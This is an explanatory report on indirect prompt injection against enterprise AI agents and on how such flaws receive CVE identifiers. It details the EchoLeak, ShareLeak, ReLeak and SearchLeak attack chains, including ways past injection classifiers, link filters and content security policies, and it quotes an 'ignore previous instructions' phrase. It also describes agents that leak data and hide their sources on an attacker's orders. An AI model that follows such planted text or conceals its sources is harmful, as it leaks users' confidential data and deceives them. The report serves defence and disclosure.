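# Indirect prompt injection in enterprise agent platforms: CVE assignment, severity scoring, disclosure and patching

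## What is indirect prompt injection, and why are enterprise agents exposed to it?

In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in content that a large language model reads, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the model acts on them although its user never typed them. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools, because an agent can search files, change records or send mail. Since 2025, some vendors of workplace agents have listed some of these flaws in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and fixed others without listing them.

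The Hacker News reported a case that shows the whole sequence. Researchers at the security firm Miggo sent a target a calendar invitation with plain-language instructions in its description. Nothing happened until the target asked Google's assistant Gemini a routine question about the week's meetings. Gemini then read the calendar, including the planted event, and followed the instructions. It summarised the target's private meetings for a given day, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the target a harmless reply. In many company calendars, the attacker could read the new event. The flaw was fixed after Miggo reported it privately.

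### One stream of text

Such an application assembles the model's input from several sources. The developer writes standing instructions, usually called the system prompt. The user types a request, and the application adds whatever it has fetched to help answer it. Microsoft's account of its own defences (2025) describes the typical case, in which a user asks for a summary of a web page and the application sends the model the request joined with the page's text. The model then continues that text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

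A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and nothing in that process enforces a difference between instructions and data. David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in the December 2025 essay *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then pastes in the CV. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A human reader would distinguish the task from the applicant's attempt to cheat, but the model receives both as a single sequence of tokens.

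Microsoft notes that a plain text file is enough to carry the attacker's instructions, and that white text on a white background or non-printing characters can hide them from the user. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, also says the text need not be visible to people, as long as the model parses it.

Developers can mark outside content as data, and they can train models to give it less weight. David C counts both as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. Microsoft calls such measures probabilistic, meaning that they make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. The claim that models have no boundary between instructions and data therefore needs qualifying. Models may well ignore a planted instruction, but no one can guarantee that they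 will, in the way that a database can guarantee that a customer's surname will never run as a command.

### From a translation prank to other people's documents

The name comes from that comparison with databases. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to ignore the directions and output a taunt, and it did. A day later the developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, after SQL injection. In SQL injection, a website builds a database command by pasting in a visitor's input, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the input separately.

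Willison hoped that model makers would offer something similar, with separate slots for instructions and data. A variant of GPT-3 already had two such slots, and injections in the data slot still worked. In April 2023 he added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the current design of language models. David C goes further and argues that the comparison is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect the same kind of fix. He prefers to call the model a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that language models are inherently confusable and that engineers can only limit the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

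In Goodside's examples, the attacker typed directly into the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that an attacker with no access to the model could instead leave instructions where an application was likely to retrieve them. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4.

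In some of the attacks Greshake and colleagues described, the attacker plants text where the victim may come across it. For example, Bing Chat had a sidebar that could read whatever page the user had open, and invisible text on the page could steer it. An attacker could also send the text directly, such as by emailing someone whose assistant processes incoming mail. The planted text could be short, containing little more than an order to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues concluded that processing untrusted text had become comparable to running untrusted code. Their qualitative demonstrations on systems from early 2023 showed that these attacks were possible, but not how often they would work.

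### When the attacker is the user

Microsoft distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the model's user, from indirect prompt injection, where the attacker gets instructions into an exchange between the model and someone else. Another Microsoft page describes that other person as a well-intentioned user who asks for help with a seemingly harmless document. Microsoft's security documents often use the abbreviation XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack) for the indirect form.

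The security company Tenable published a clear case of direct prompt injection on 11 December 2025. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how its researchers used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents with little or no programming, to make a travel-booking agent that served customers without human help. They stored invented names and card numbers in a SharePoint file, and gave the agent actions to create, fetch and update reservations and a knowledge base of optional extras and their prices. SecurityBrief UK reports that the agent's instructions required it to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking.

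The researchers then posed as a customer. When they asked which actions the agent could perform, it declined to answer. They then phrased the question as a block of "agent instructions" and got the full list. Next they requested reservations 23 to 25. The builders had chosen an action that fetches a single record, expecting it to limit each customer to one booking, but the agent ran it once for each number and returned card details for all three. Finally, they told the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did, because permission to edit a reservation included permission to edit its price.

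This was direct injection throughout, because the attacker typed the prompts and no document carried hidden text. It was also partly a failure of ordinary access control. Tenable notes that the request for several records involved no trick. The agent could read every customer's record and write to every field, and only a paragraph of instructions limited how it used that access. Tenable built the agent itself and sells products for securing such systems, so the test doesn't show how many real agents have the same setup. It does show that written instructions give little protection when an agent's permissions are too broad.

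In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) reserves "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. He complains that many people now use the term for any trick that makes a chatbot say something embarrassing, which he calls jailbreaking. Tenable's case fits his narrower definition because the company's instructions and a stranger's messages shared one input.

### A link that fills in the prompt

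A third route fits the definition less neatly. Many assistants accept a prompt inside a web address. *Reprompt* (2026), a report by the security company Varonis, gives the example of a link to Microsoft's consumer Copilot that ends in "?q=Hello". Opening it has the same effect as typing "Hello" and pressing enter. An attacker can put a much longer prompt in the link and send it to somebody else. The Reprompt attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, but five months later Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described the same entry point in that product's search page. One click on a genuine Microsoft link ran the attacker's instructions in the victim's session, with the victim's access to mail and files.

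Sources differ on whether such a link counts as indirect injection. The attacker wrote the text and the victim never typed it, which suggests that it does. However, the text arrives where the user's own request would go, and the model has retrieved nothing. Microsoft's 2025 definition easily covers the link, because the attacker gets instructions into a victim's exchange with the model. Greshake and colleagues included a similar delivery method, in which the victim copies text from the attacker's website and pastes it into ChatGPT. But Microsoft's Defender researchers, writing about attempts to tamper with assistants' memory, list malicious links separately from prompts embedded in documents, and apply the XPIA label only to the embedded prompts.

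A prompt delivered through a link is better read as indirect injection by an unusual route. The attacker acts with the victim's authority and the victim bears the harm, which separates indirect injection from Tenable's case. The route still matters in practice, because a defence that marks retrieved content as untrusted will not mark the attacker's words when they arrive as the user's request.

Real businesses also routinely put prompts in links to promote themselves. Over 60 days, the Defender researchers found about 50 different prompts from 31 such companies, mostly behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The companies used these prompts to try to get a visitor's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. How well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time.

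### Copilots, agent builders and whose permissions they use

Companies face these attacks on two kinds of product. The first is the enterprise copilot, an assistant that the vendor runs and that reads an organisation's mail, files and messages with the permissions of the employee who asks. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the best-known example, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024. When an employee asks a question, the system searches the material open to that employee and adds what it finds to the model's input. An outsider cannot query Copilot but can send the employee an email, which the search may later retrieve along with confidential files. If the model then follows instructions in the email, it does so with the employee's access.

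A low-code agent builder, such as Copilot Studio or Salesforce's Agentforce, lets customers assemble their own agents. Someone at the company, often not a programmer, connects data sources, chooses the event that starts the agent (its trigger) and adds tools. Such an agent need not use the permissions of the person interacting with it. A traveller chatting with an agent like Tenable's would have no SharePoint account at the travel company, so the agent would reach the file through access that its owner had granted.

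Triggers and data sources can also unintentionally let strangers send text to an agent. *ForcedLeak* (Willison, 2025) summarises an attack on Agentforce that Sasi Levi and Noma Security reported. The instructions arrived through Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that adds web form entries to a company's sales records. The agent followed them when a Salesforce user later asked it about the entry containing them.

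Vendor and customer each control part of the result, and the split differs between the two products.

| Part of the system | Enterprise copilot | Low-code agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model, injection filters, display of answers | Vendor | Vendor |
| Standing instructions | Vendor | Customer writes the agent's own |
| Data within reach | Customer, through file permissions and labels | Customer, by connecting sources |
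| Tools | Mostly vendor | Customer selects and limits them |
| What starts a run | An employee's request | A trigger the customer chooses |

For copilots, Microsoft points customers to sensitivity labels and Purview, its data-governance product, to control which files Copilot uses. Microsoft builds other limits into the product. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Customers who build their own agents are responsible for much more. Salesforce was able to respond to ForcedLeak by correcting its list of domains from which the interface may load images and adding a mechanism to stop agents linking to untrusted domains. Microsoft could not have fixed Tenable's agent with a comparable change, because the agent's builder has to decide which fields a traveller may edit.

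### Three conditions for data theft

By Willison's quick test, an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Suppose a maker of kitchen appliances builds an agent to handle warranty claims. Whenever someone submits the claim form on the company's website, the agent looks up the order in the sales database and emails a reply to the address on the form, without any employee having to open anything. The customer's description of the fault is the untrusted content. The database contains private data, including names, addresses and purchases, and the email tool can send that data outside the company. An attacker could write in the description that the dishwasher leaks and that, to process the claim, the agent must include the fifty most recent orders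 in its reply.

Removing one condition completely is difficult. If the company allows replies only to an address already on file for the order, an attacker who has placed an order can still receive data at that address. If it removes the email tool and has the agent leave a draft for staff in a web console, an image request can still carry the data away if the console loads images from outside addresses. Willison warns that such channels are almost limitless. It is more reliable to restrict the database lookup to the order that belongs to the person making the claim, because a successful injection then gains the attacker very little. David C recommends the same principle, that a model handling a party's text should have no more privileges than that party.

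The test covers only data theft. An agent with no way to send data out can still approve a false refund, and Microsoft lists unintended actions as a separate kind of harm. If an agent meets all three conditions, its safety depends on the model not following the planted text. An attack may still fail, since models do not respond identically each time.

### The terms for reporting a flaw

Researchers and vendors describe such weaknesses in products using the terms of ordinary software security. Microsoft calls a successful injection a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend.

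**Coordinated disclosure** means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing it once the vendor has had time to fix it. Aim Security did this with EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the flaw was made public on 11 June.

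A **CVE record** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public entry that gives one vulnerability in a named product a unique identifier, so that researchers, vendors and customers know they are discussing the same flaw. SearchLeak, for example, is CVE-2026-42824.

A **CNA**, or CVE Numbering Authority, is an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers within a stated scope. It is often the vendor of the affected product. For example, Microsoft's entry for SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), names Microsoft as the issuing authority.

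The **Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)** catalogues types of weakness and is used to classify the flaw behind a CVE record. Microsoft filed SearchLeak under CWE-77, command injection, which covers failure to neutralise special elements in a command. If David C is right, the label fits awkwardly because a prompt has no fixed set of special elements to neutralise.

**CVSS**, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is a formula that converts a fixed set of a vulnerability's properties, such as whether the victim has to click something, into a severity score from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave SearchLeak a base score of 6.5. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that this is a medium rating, but that the flaw is critical on Microsoft's own severity scale.

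## How does a planted instruction turn into a data leak?

Willison's three conditions identify agents that are open to data theft. For an attack on one to succeed, the planted text must reach the model, and the model must act on it. The agent must also have authority to read something worth stealing, and the data needs a route out of the organisation, called the exfiltration channel. Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that analysts should examine the model together with the software around it. Even a model that is modestly susceptible to planted text can do serious harm if that software gives it too much authority.

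Two flaws that Microsoft has patched show these stages in different kinds of product. EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had several layers of defence, while ShareLeak affected agents built in Copilot Studio, where the attacker had much less to get past.

### EchoLeak: getting an email in front of the model

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Ravia's team at Aim Security turned one email from an outsider to an employee into a data leak.

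The attack can work without the employee opening the attacker's email, as long as Copilot retrieves the email when it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats to answer a question.

The attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask. Many search systems of this kind convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Ravia assumed for simplicity that Copilot did the same, though Microsoft had not published the details. An email on a single subject would then come up only for related questions, so Aim wrote one long email that the system would split into many passages. Each passage opened with a common office topic, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the same instructions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation,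 the practice of adding search results to a model's input.

Aim had also considered a more technical method, which used copies of a text with randomly changed characters. Closeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is usually measured by cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Using one of OpenAI's embedding models, the team found that random character changes could lower a text's similarity to the original to 0.7, which was less than the similarity between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". The team expected a language model to still understand the altered text, so altered copies might have covered many subjects. But the team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it couldn't choose copies to suit that model. The plain topic headings were enough to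 bring up the email for questions on various subjects, although Ravia gives no success rate.

Microsoft also had a prompt-injection classifier, a separate filter that tries to recognise and block injected instructions before the model acts on them. Aim got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Ravia says this was easy and blames a shortage of realistic training data, since an injection can use any topic, tone or language.

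More training data may not be enough to detect planted instructions, because much office email consists of requests. A sentence that asks a colleague to collect some figures could also steer an assistant, and its wording may not show which the writer intended. Ravia calls detecting such an email inherently difficult, though not completely unattainable.

### What the model did with the email

The model's input now contained the attacker's instructions along with the employee's question and the company's material. The instructions were to select the most sensitive information available and write it into a web address.

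Suppose an employee has been asking Copilot about the price of a planned acquisition, and then asks how to book parental leave. The search finds the passage about leave in the attacker's email. The earlier messages are still part of the conversation, so the model can take the price from them. The attacker doesn't need to know that an acquisition is planned, because the model selects what to leak.

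The leak could include anything in the model's input at that moment, such as the chat history, the files Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details like the user's name. Its contents depended on what the employee had asked and what the search had found, so it did not expose the whole mailbox at once.

Ravia calls this behaviour an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data from elsewhere without the user's explicit consent. He wants a narrower term than prompt injection because precise names can lead to precise defences. His example is the stack overflow, one kind of memory error, for which programmers developed the stack canary, a known value placed in memory. If the value has changed, the program stops. This works because the program can compare two values exactly, but no comparable check exists for whether a sentence in Copilot's answer came from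 the employee's question or from the attacker's email.

The email also told the model never to refer to it, and gave compliance as the reason. Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, but here the model left the email out. According to Reddy and Gujral, whose case study draws on Aim's report, the victim would have noticed only what looked like a broken link or image.

### Getting out through an allowed domain

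Copilot could not send email on its own, so Aim first tried a link. A web address can carry extra data after the name of the page, and servers log the addresses that browsers request. If the model writes a link to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address, a single click sends the data to that server.

Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot removed links to outside sites before showing an answer. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a simple text notation. The filter caught Markdown's common form of link, in which the address directly follows the link's text, but missed another valid form, in which the address appears elsewhere in the answer. With this second form, Aim had an attack that worked if the employee clicked the link.

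An image removed the need for a click, because a browser requests an image as soon as it displays the answer. Markdown writes images in almost the same way as links, so they got through the same gap in the filter. However, Copilot's content security policy lists the sites a page may load material from. The list for images had about 30 entries, nearly all Microsoft services. The attacker's server was not on it, so the browser blocked the request.

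The team therefore looked for an allowed site that would pass the request on. They found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address, but only after the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams service did the same without an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams then fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

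Aim called EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" AI vulnerability because the victim doesn't have to click on anything, though they still have to ask Copilot something that brings up the email. Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Hiding stolen data in a web address was an old technique by then. Aim's contribution was to get such an attack past a classifier, a link filter and a content security policy in a widely used product without a click.

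Matsuoka separates controlled demonstrations from confirmed compromises of real systems, and EchoLeak is a demonstration. Aim built a working attack, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

### ShareLeak: a comment that reached the system instructions

ShareLeak, which the security company Capsule Security found in November 2025, did not need a search or a hidden image. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) and CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describe Capsule's findings. The official description, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), does not mention a form, model or email, so the technical account depends on Capsule's own claims.

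The attack targeted agents that process SharePoint form submissions. The attacker typed instructions into an ordinary field, such as the comments field, on a public form. The agent was set up to read every submission, whereas EchoLeak depended on a search retrieving the attacker's email.

Capsule's comment contained a fake system message. Developers usually send a chat model its input as a series of messages, labelling their own standing instructions "system" and the person's request "user". According to VentureBeat, Copilot Studio joined the comment directly to the agent's system instructions without sanitizing it. The model then followed the attacker's instructions instead of the ones the agent's builder had written.

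The agent then queried its connected SharePoint lists and collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. It sent them to the attacker's address using its Outlook action, which lets a Copilot Studio agent send email. The attacker had no filter to evade at this stage because the builder had already given the agent a way to send data out.

In Capsule's own tests, two protections failed to stop the leak. One of Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the data was still sent. Data-loss prevention software, which checks outgoing information against an organisation's rules, for example to stop employees mailing out customer records, did not block the email either. Capsule says the system treated the message as authorised because it went through a legitimate Outlook action. If that is right, the agent's permission to use Outlook was enough for the email to be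 sent, and nothing checked whose instructions the agent was following.

VentureBeat does not identify the mechanism that raised the flag or say whether the tests came before Microsoft's January 2026 patch. So it isn't clear whether the flag was supposed to block the request and failed, or only recorded it for an administrator to review. A flag that only records a request can't stop an email from being sent. Copilot Studio does let customers connect an outside security product that approves or refuses each use of a tool before it runs.

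Capsule sells such a product, and it launched publicly and announced $7 million in funding on the day it published ShareLeak, so it had a commercial reason to stress that the built-in protections had failed. Microsoft patched the flaw and gave it a CVE identifier, which supports Capsule's central claim but doesn't confirm what happened to the flag or the data-loss prevention in the tests.

### The two chains side by side

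| Stage | EchoLeak | ShareLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | An outsider's email, found by Copilot's search | A comment in a SharePoint form that the agent processes |
| Model behaviour | Selects the most sensitive data in its input and writes it into an image address | Drops its assigned task, looks up customer records and emails them |
| Authority used | The employee's read access to mail, files and chats | The agent's connections to SharePoint lists and Outlook |
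| Exfiltration channel | An image request that a Teams service passes on | An email sent by the Outlook action |
| Failed safeguard | Injection classifier, link filter, image policy and source references | A safety flag that did not stop the request, and data-loss prevention that did not act (both in Capsule's tests) |

The two attacks differ most in their exfiltration channel. Aim spent most of its effort finding a way to get data out of a product that was not supposed to have one. Capsule's attack used the agent's ability to email people outside the company, which many agents need in order to answer customers. VentureBeat advises companies to let such agents send email only internally. That would have closed this channel, but it would also prevent much of what companies build these agents to do.

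### Which failures were ordinary software defects?

One way to sort the failures is by whether a developer could state the exact rule a component broke and enforce it every time. The link filter clearly had an ordinary defect. It was meant to remove links to outside sites but missed a valid way of writing them. A developer can add the missing form and test that the filter now removes it.

The Teams service also had a conventional weakness. Reddy and Gujral classify this step as server-side request forgery, a long-known web flaw in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chose. The browser applied Copilot's content security policy correctly, but the policy trusted a service that would fetch pages from anywhere. Varonis describes SearchLeak, the later attack on Copilot's search page, as combining one AI-specific weakness (the prompt carried in a link) with two classic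 web bugs, one of which was also server-side request forgery.

The rule that the model broke is much harder to state. It can't be "ignore any instructions in retrieved text", because an employee may ask Copilot what a client is requesting in an email, or ask it to fill in a document according to a template's directions. Retrieved text is supposed to influence the answer. In EchoLeak, it influenced the answer in a way the employee would never have agreed to, and the model had no exact test for that. The classifier has the same problem, since it can only estimate from the wording whether a request is hostile.

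Copilot's source references failed for the same reason. They might have led the employee to the strange email, but the attacker could instruct the model to omit it from the references. A safeguard that depends on the model's output is of little use once an attacker is directing the model. A conventional program could instead list every passage that the search had added to the input, regardless of what the model wrote.

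Some failures fall between the two groups. In ShareLeak, a developer could strip out fake system labels or put form text in a separate message from the standing instructions, so failing to do so looks like an ordinary defect. But these fixes would only stop the planted text from looking like system instructions, and a model may also follow a plain sentence in a comment field. EchoLeak's instructions were phrased as ordinary requests to the recipient, and they worked. According to CSO Online, Capsule's researchers said the root cause of ShareLeak was the lack of any reliable separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

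Copilot's search also combined an outsider's email with internal documents. Reddy and Gujral regard this as a breach of least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. Combining them was a design decision rather than a coding error. A mail assistant that could not read messages from customers and suppliers would be little help with most inboxes.

EchoLeak therefore contained at least two defects that developers could fix in the usual way, and Aim needed both for the zero-click version. ShareLeak had one such defect, at the entry point. After that, according to Capsule, the lists and the Outlook action worked as the builder had configured them.

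A later set of attacks on Copilot shows why the distinction matters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes ReLeak, which the same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, published in December 2026. The attacks again began with an email, and Microsoft's injection defences again failed to stop them. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that Copilot did not carry out direct orders, but could be deceived by instructions that looked like legitimate requests. The team had found three new ways to get the data out:

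- Copilot put the data into an image address, which Microsoft's search engine Bing then fetched.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link, which Microsoft's background systems followed, even after the chat had ended.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data to an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation said the isolated environment for such code blocked outgoing traffic.

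Each of these exits breaks a rule that a developer can state, and Microsoft patched all three. The entry had changed very little since EchoLeak. This is good evidence that closing one exit does not change the model's behaviour, and that new features can add more. It is weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could repeat the attack, because the researchers already knew the product well and used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts.

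### The confused deputy

David C compares a language model to a confused deputy, a software security term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. On Unix systems, for example, the program that changes passwords runs with an administrator's privileges because ordinary users may not edit the protected file that stores passwords. If a bug lets users choose whose entry the program changes, any user can make it reset the administrator's password.

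Ravia makes this comparison without using the term. He describes the attacker's email as a program with few privileges and the language model as a privileged program that fetches protected data for it. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, used the term when he discussed ShareLeak with VentureBeat.

This idea explains why access controls did not prevent either leak. Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, and the agent queried lists and sent email through connections it was allowed to use. The attacker did not steal a password or take over an account. Permission systems check who is performing an action, and in both cases they identified the actor correctly.

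The comparison is less useful for finding a fix. The password program can check which user started it and refuse to change anyone else's entry. In EchoLeak, the model received the employee's question and the attacker's email as one input and drew on both for its answer, so the attacker made no separate request that the system could have checked against an outsider's rights. Microsoft also could not simply have given the model an outsider's access for that answer, because the employee's question needed the employee's access. This difficulty underlies David C's view that language models are inherently confusable.

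ShareLeak is closer to the ordinary case. Nobody inside the company had asked the agent a question. It ran only to process a stranger's submission, so its builder could have followed David C's principle and limited its access to data that the stranger was entitled to see. That would have excluded other customers' phone numbers.

EchoLeak also involved a second, conventional confused deputy, the Teams service. Copilot's page blocked the browser from contacting the attacker's server, but Teams could reach that server and did so for anyone who supplied its address. A developer can fix such a service by restricting the addresses it fetches, without changing the language model.

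## When does such a flaw qualify for a CVE?

A prompt-injection flaw can qualify for a CVE when planted text does harm through a weakness in a particular product. A language model's general tendency to follow such text usually isn't enough. The vendor often makes the first decision on whether a flaw qualifies, because many vendors are the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for their own products.

CNAs decide whether a flaw qualifies by applying the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, which took effect on 25 August 2026. The term "prompt injection" does not appear in the rules, so CNAs apply the general rules to such flaws. "MUST" marks an obligation, "SHOULD" a recommendation and "MAY" a free choice, and many of the relevant rules are recommendations. New versions do not apply to existing records, so the identifiers for ShareLeak and SearchLeak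 were assigned under earlier wording.

### What counts as a vulnerability?

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy.

EchoLeak fits both parts. The product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had weaknesses that included a gap in its link filter, and the attacker's email used that gap to get confidential data out. The leak broke an implicit policy even if Microsoft had never promised to prevent it, because a company doesn't need to state in writing that strangers may not read its files.

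Planted text that only changes an answer may not qualify for a CVE. Under rule 4.1.2, CNAs should not treat behaviour as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. An email that makes Copilot answer in rhyme shows that an injection worked, but its sender gains nothing. The sender would gain access to a file if the email made Copilot send it out. Microsoft also requires a security impact.

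Under Rule 4.1.6, CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability. This matters for products with a prompt-injection classifier. Exceptions include a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific vulnerability in how a developer implemented the technique.

The rule treats two steps of EchoLeak differently. Getting past Microsoft's classifier would probably not qualify alone, since a classifier only estimates whether text is hostile. The gap in the link filter looks like an implementation flaw, because the filter had a defined function. A vendor therefore can't reject the whole report just because one step evaded a classifier, and still needs to assess the leak separately.

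Version 4.1.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) illustrated the exception with a product that explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. Under that wording, a researcher could have tried to use a vendor's advertising to show that a classifier's failure was a vulnerability. The new wording focuses on the technique and how well the developer built it.

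If a CNA still can't decide after a reasonable effort, rule 4.4.3 recommends that it assign an identifier so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. This default is important for a type of flaw whose status experts still argue about, though the CNA itself judges whether it is in doubt.

### AI and cloud hosting are not enough to refuse

Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs from using the type of technology as the "sole basis" for deciding whether to assign a CVE ID. Its examples include cloud services, artificial intelligence and machine learning. The rule dates from version 4.0, and when the CVE Program announced that version in 2024, it told CNAs that nothing was automatically excluded.

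A vendor therefore can't refuse an identifier just because the flaw involves a language model or because the product runs only on its own servers. It can still refuse on the grounds that the flaw meets neither condition in Rule 4.2.2.2, which recommends disclosure and a CVE if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. A vendor could argue this if it found an injection flaw in its hosted assistant, fixed it the same day and saw no sign that anyone had exploited it.

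That argument depends heavily on the vendor's own judgement. In the 2024 announcement, the CVE Program encouraged assigning CVEs to sufficiently harmful flaws that might become public, even when customers didn't need to take any action. It also confirmed that the CNA decides what "significant harm" means.

If a researcher plans to publish, Rule 4.2.2.1 may apply. It recommends a CVE whenever the CNA has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope and expects someone to disclose it publicly, even without significant harm or a need for customer action. Because this too is a recommendation, a vendor that declines to assign a CVE has not broken a mandatory rule.

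Microsoft has assigned CVEs to flaws when customers had nothing to install. It issued CVE-2026-26129 for another information leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot and said that customers did not need to take any action. SearchLeak's record also has the tag for exclusively hosted services, according to the change history in CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026).

### What happens when a vendor refuses?

Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that more than 530 organisations can assign CVE identifiers. Each of these CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) must stay within its published scope. A vendor's scope often covers its own products, while a security company's may cover flaws it discovers in products no other CNA covers. Rule 4.2.1 gives the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first opportunity to assign an identifier or decline, so Microsoft decides first on a flaw in Copilot.

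If a vendor refuses to assign a CVE, a Root or a CNA of last resort may become involved. A Root oversees a group of CNAs. A CNA of last resort has a broader scope and can assign an identifier when the usual CNA does not. The next step depends on whether the flaw is already public and why the vendor refused.

| Status of the flaw | Vendor's response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Declines, or does not respond within 72 hours | A Root decides whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, the Root directs a CNA of last resort or another suitable CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. |
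| Not public | Finds no vulnerability | The requester must follow the dispute process. |
| Not public | Accepts the vulnerability but chooses not to assign | The requester may assign an identifier, if it is a CNA with suitable scope, or ask a CNA of last resort to do so. |

Suppose a researcher reports that a form entry makes an agent email out customer records. The vendor replies that all language models can follow planted text, so the product has no vulnerability. While the report remains private, the researcher can file a dispute. Once the details are public, a Root must make its own decision, though it may agree with the vendor.

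Version 4.2.0 made the option in the last row of the table easier to use. If both sides agree that a vulnerability exists, the requester no longer needs to start a dispute over the missing identifier. The new rule 3.2.4.2 also requires CNAs to offer a way to request identifiers without terms that restrict assigning and publishing them. A vendor that accepts requests only through a bug-bounty form whose terms forbid publication would risk losing its right to decide first whether to assign an identifier.

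Some AI companies may soon issue CVE identifiers for flaws they discover. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which they could do so, except for products whose vendors are CNAs. A company that found an injection flaw in Copilot would therefore still have to ask Microsoft for an identifier. When the vendor is not a CNA, the company can assign an identifier after 72 hours if nobody else has.

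### How disputes run

Under rule 4.6, anyone may dispute a decision about whether a vulnerability exists, the assignment of an identifier, or the content of a record. CNAs should try to settle the disagreement with the people involved before anyone starts the formal procedure. If a published record remains contested, the CVE Program can mark it "disputed" and must explain why in the record.

A dispute over a CVE record may never be resolved. According to the October 2025 minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which manages the rules, members discussed permanently disputed records. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make final decisions. Others preferred to show both positions and let users judge according to their own circumstances. Under the second approach, a prompt injection record could include both a researcher's description of a data leak and the vendor's position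 that the behaviour is intended.

The CNAs of last resort, which would handle refusals, are also under pressure from incomplete reports and growing queues, according to notes summarising comments by Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency (CVE Program, 2026). He spoke at the CVE Program's July 2026 forum on the use of AI to find vulnerabilities. These CNAs depend on vendors for knowledge of the product, which is a particular problem with hosted assistants because outsiders cannot inspect the code.

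### One model, one product or one attack path?

Once a CNA accepts that a vulnerability exists, it has to decide how many identifiers to assign. Two products may use the same model, one email may be able to extract data in several ways, and an attacker can reword the email endlessly. Under the counting rules, the number of identifiers depends mainly on what developers can fix separately.

| Situation | Likely number | Rule |
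|---|---|---|
| Two differently worded emails use the same gap in a link filter | One | 4.2.11 |
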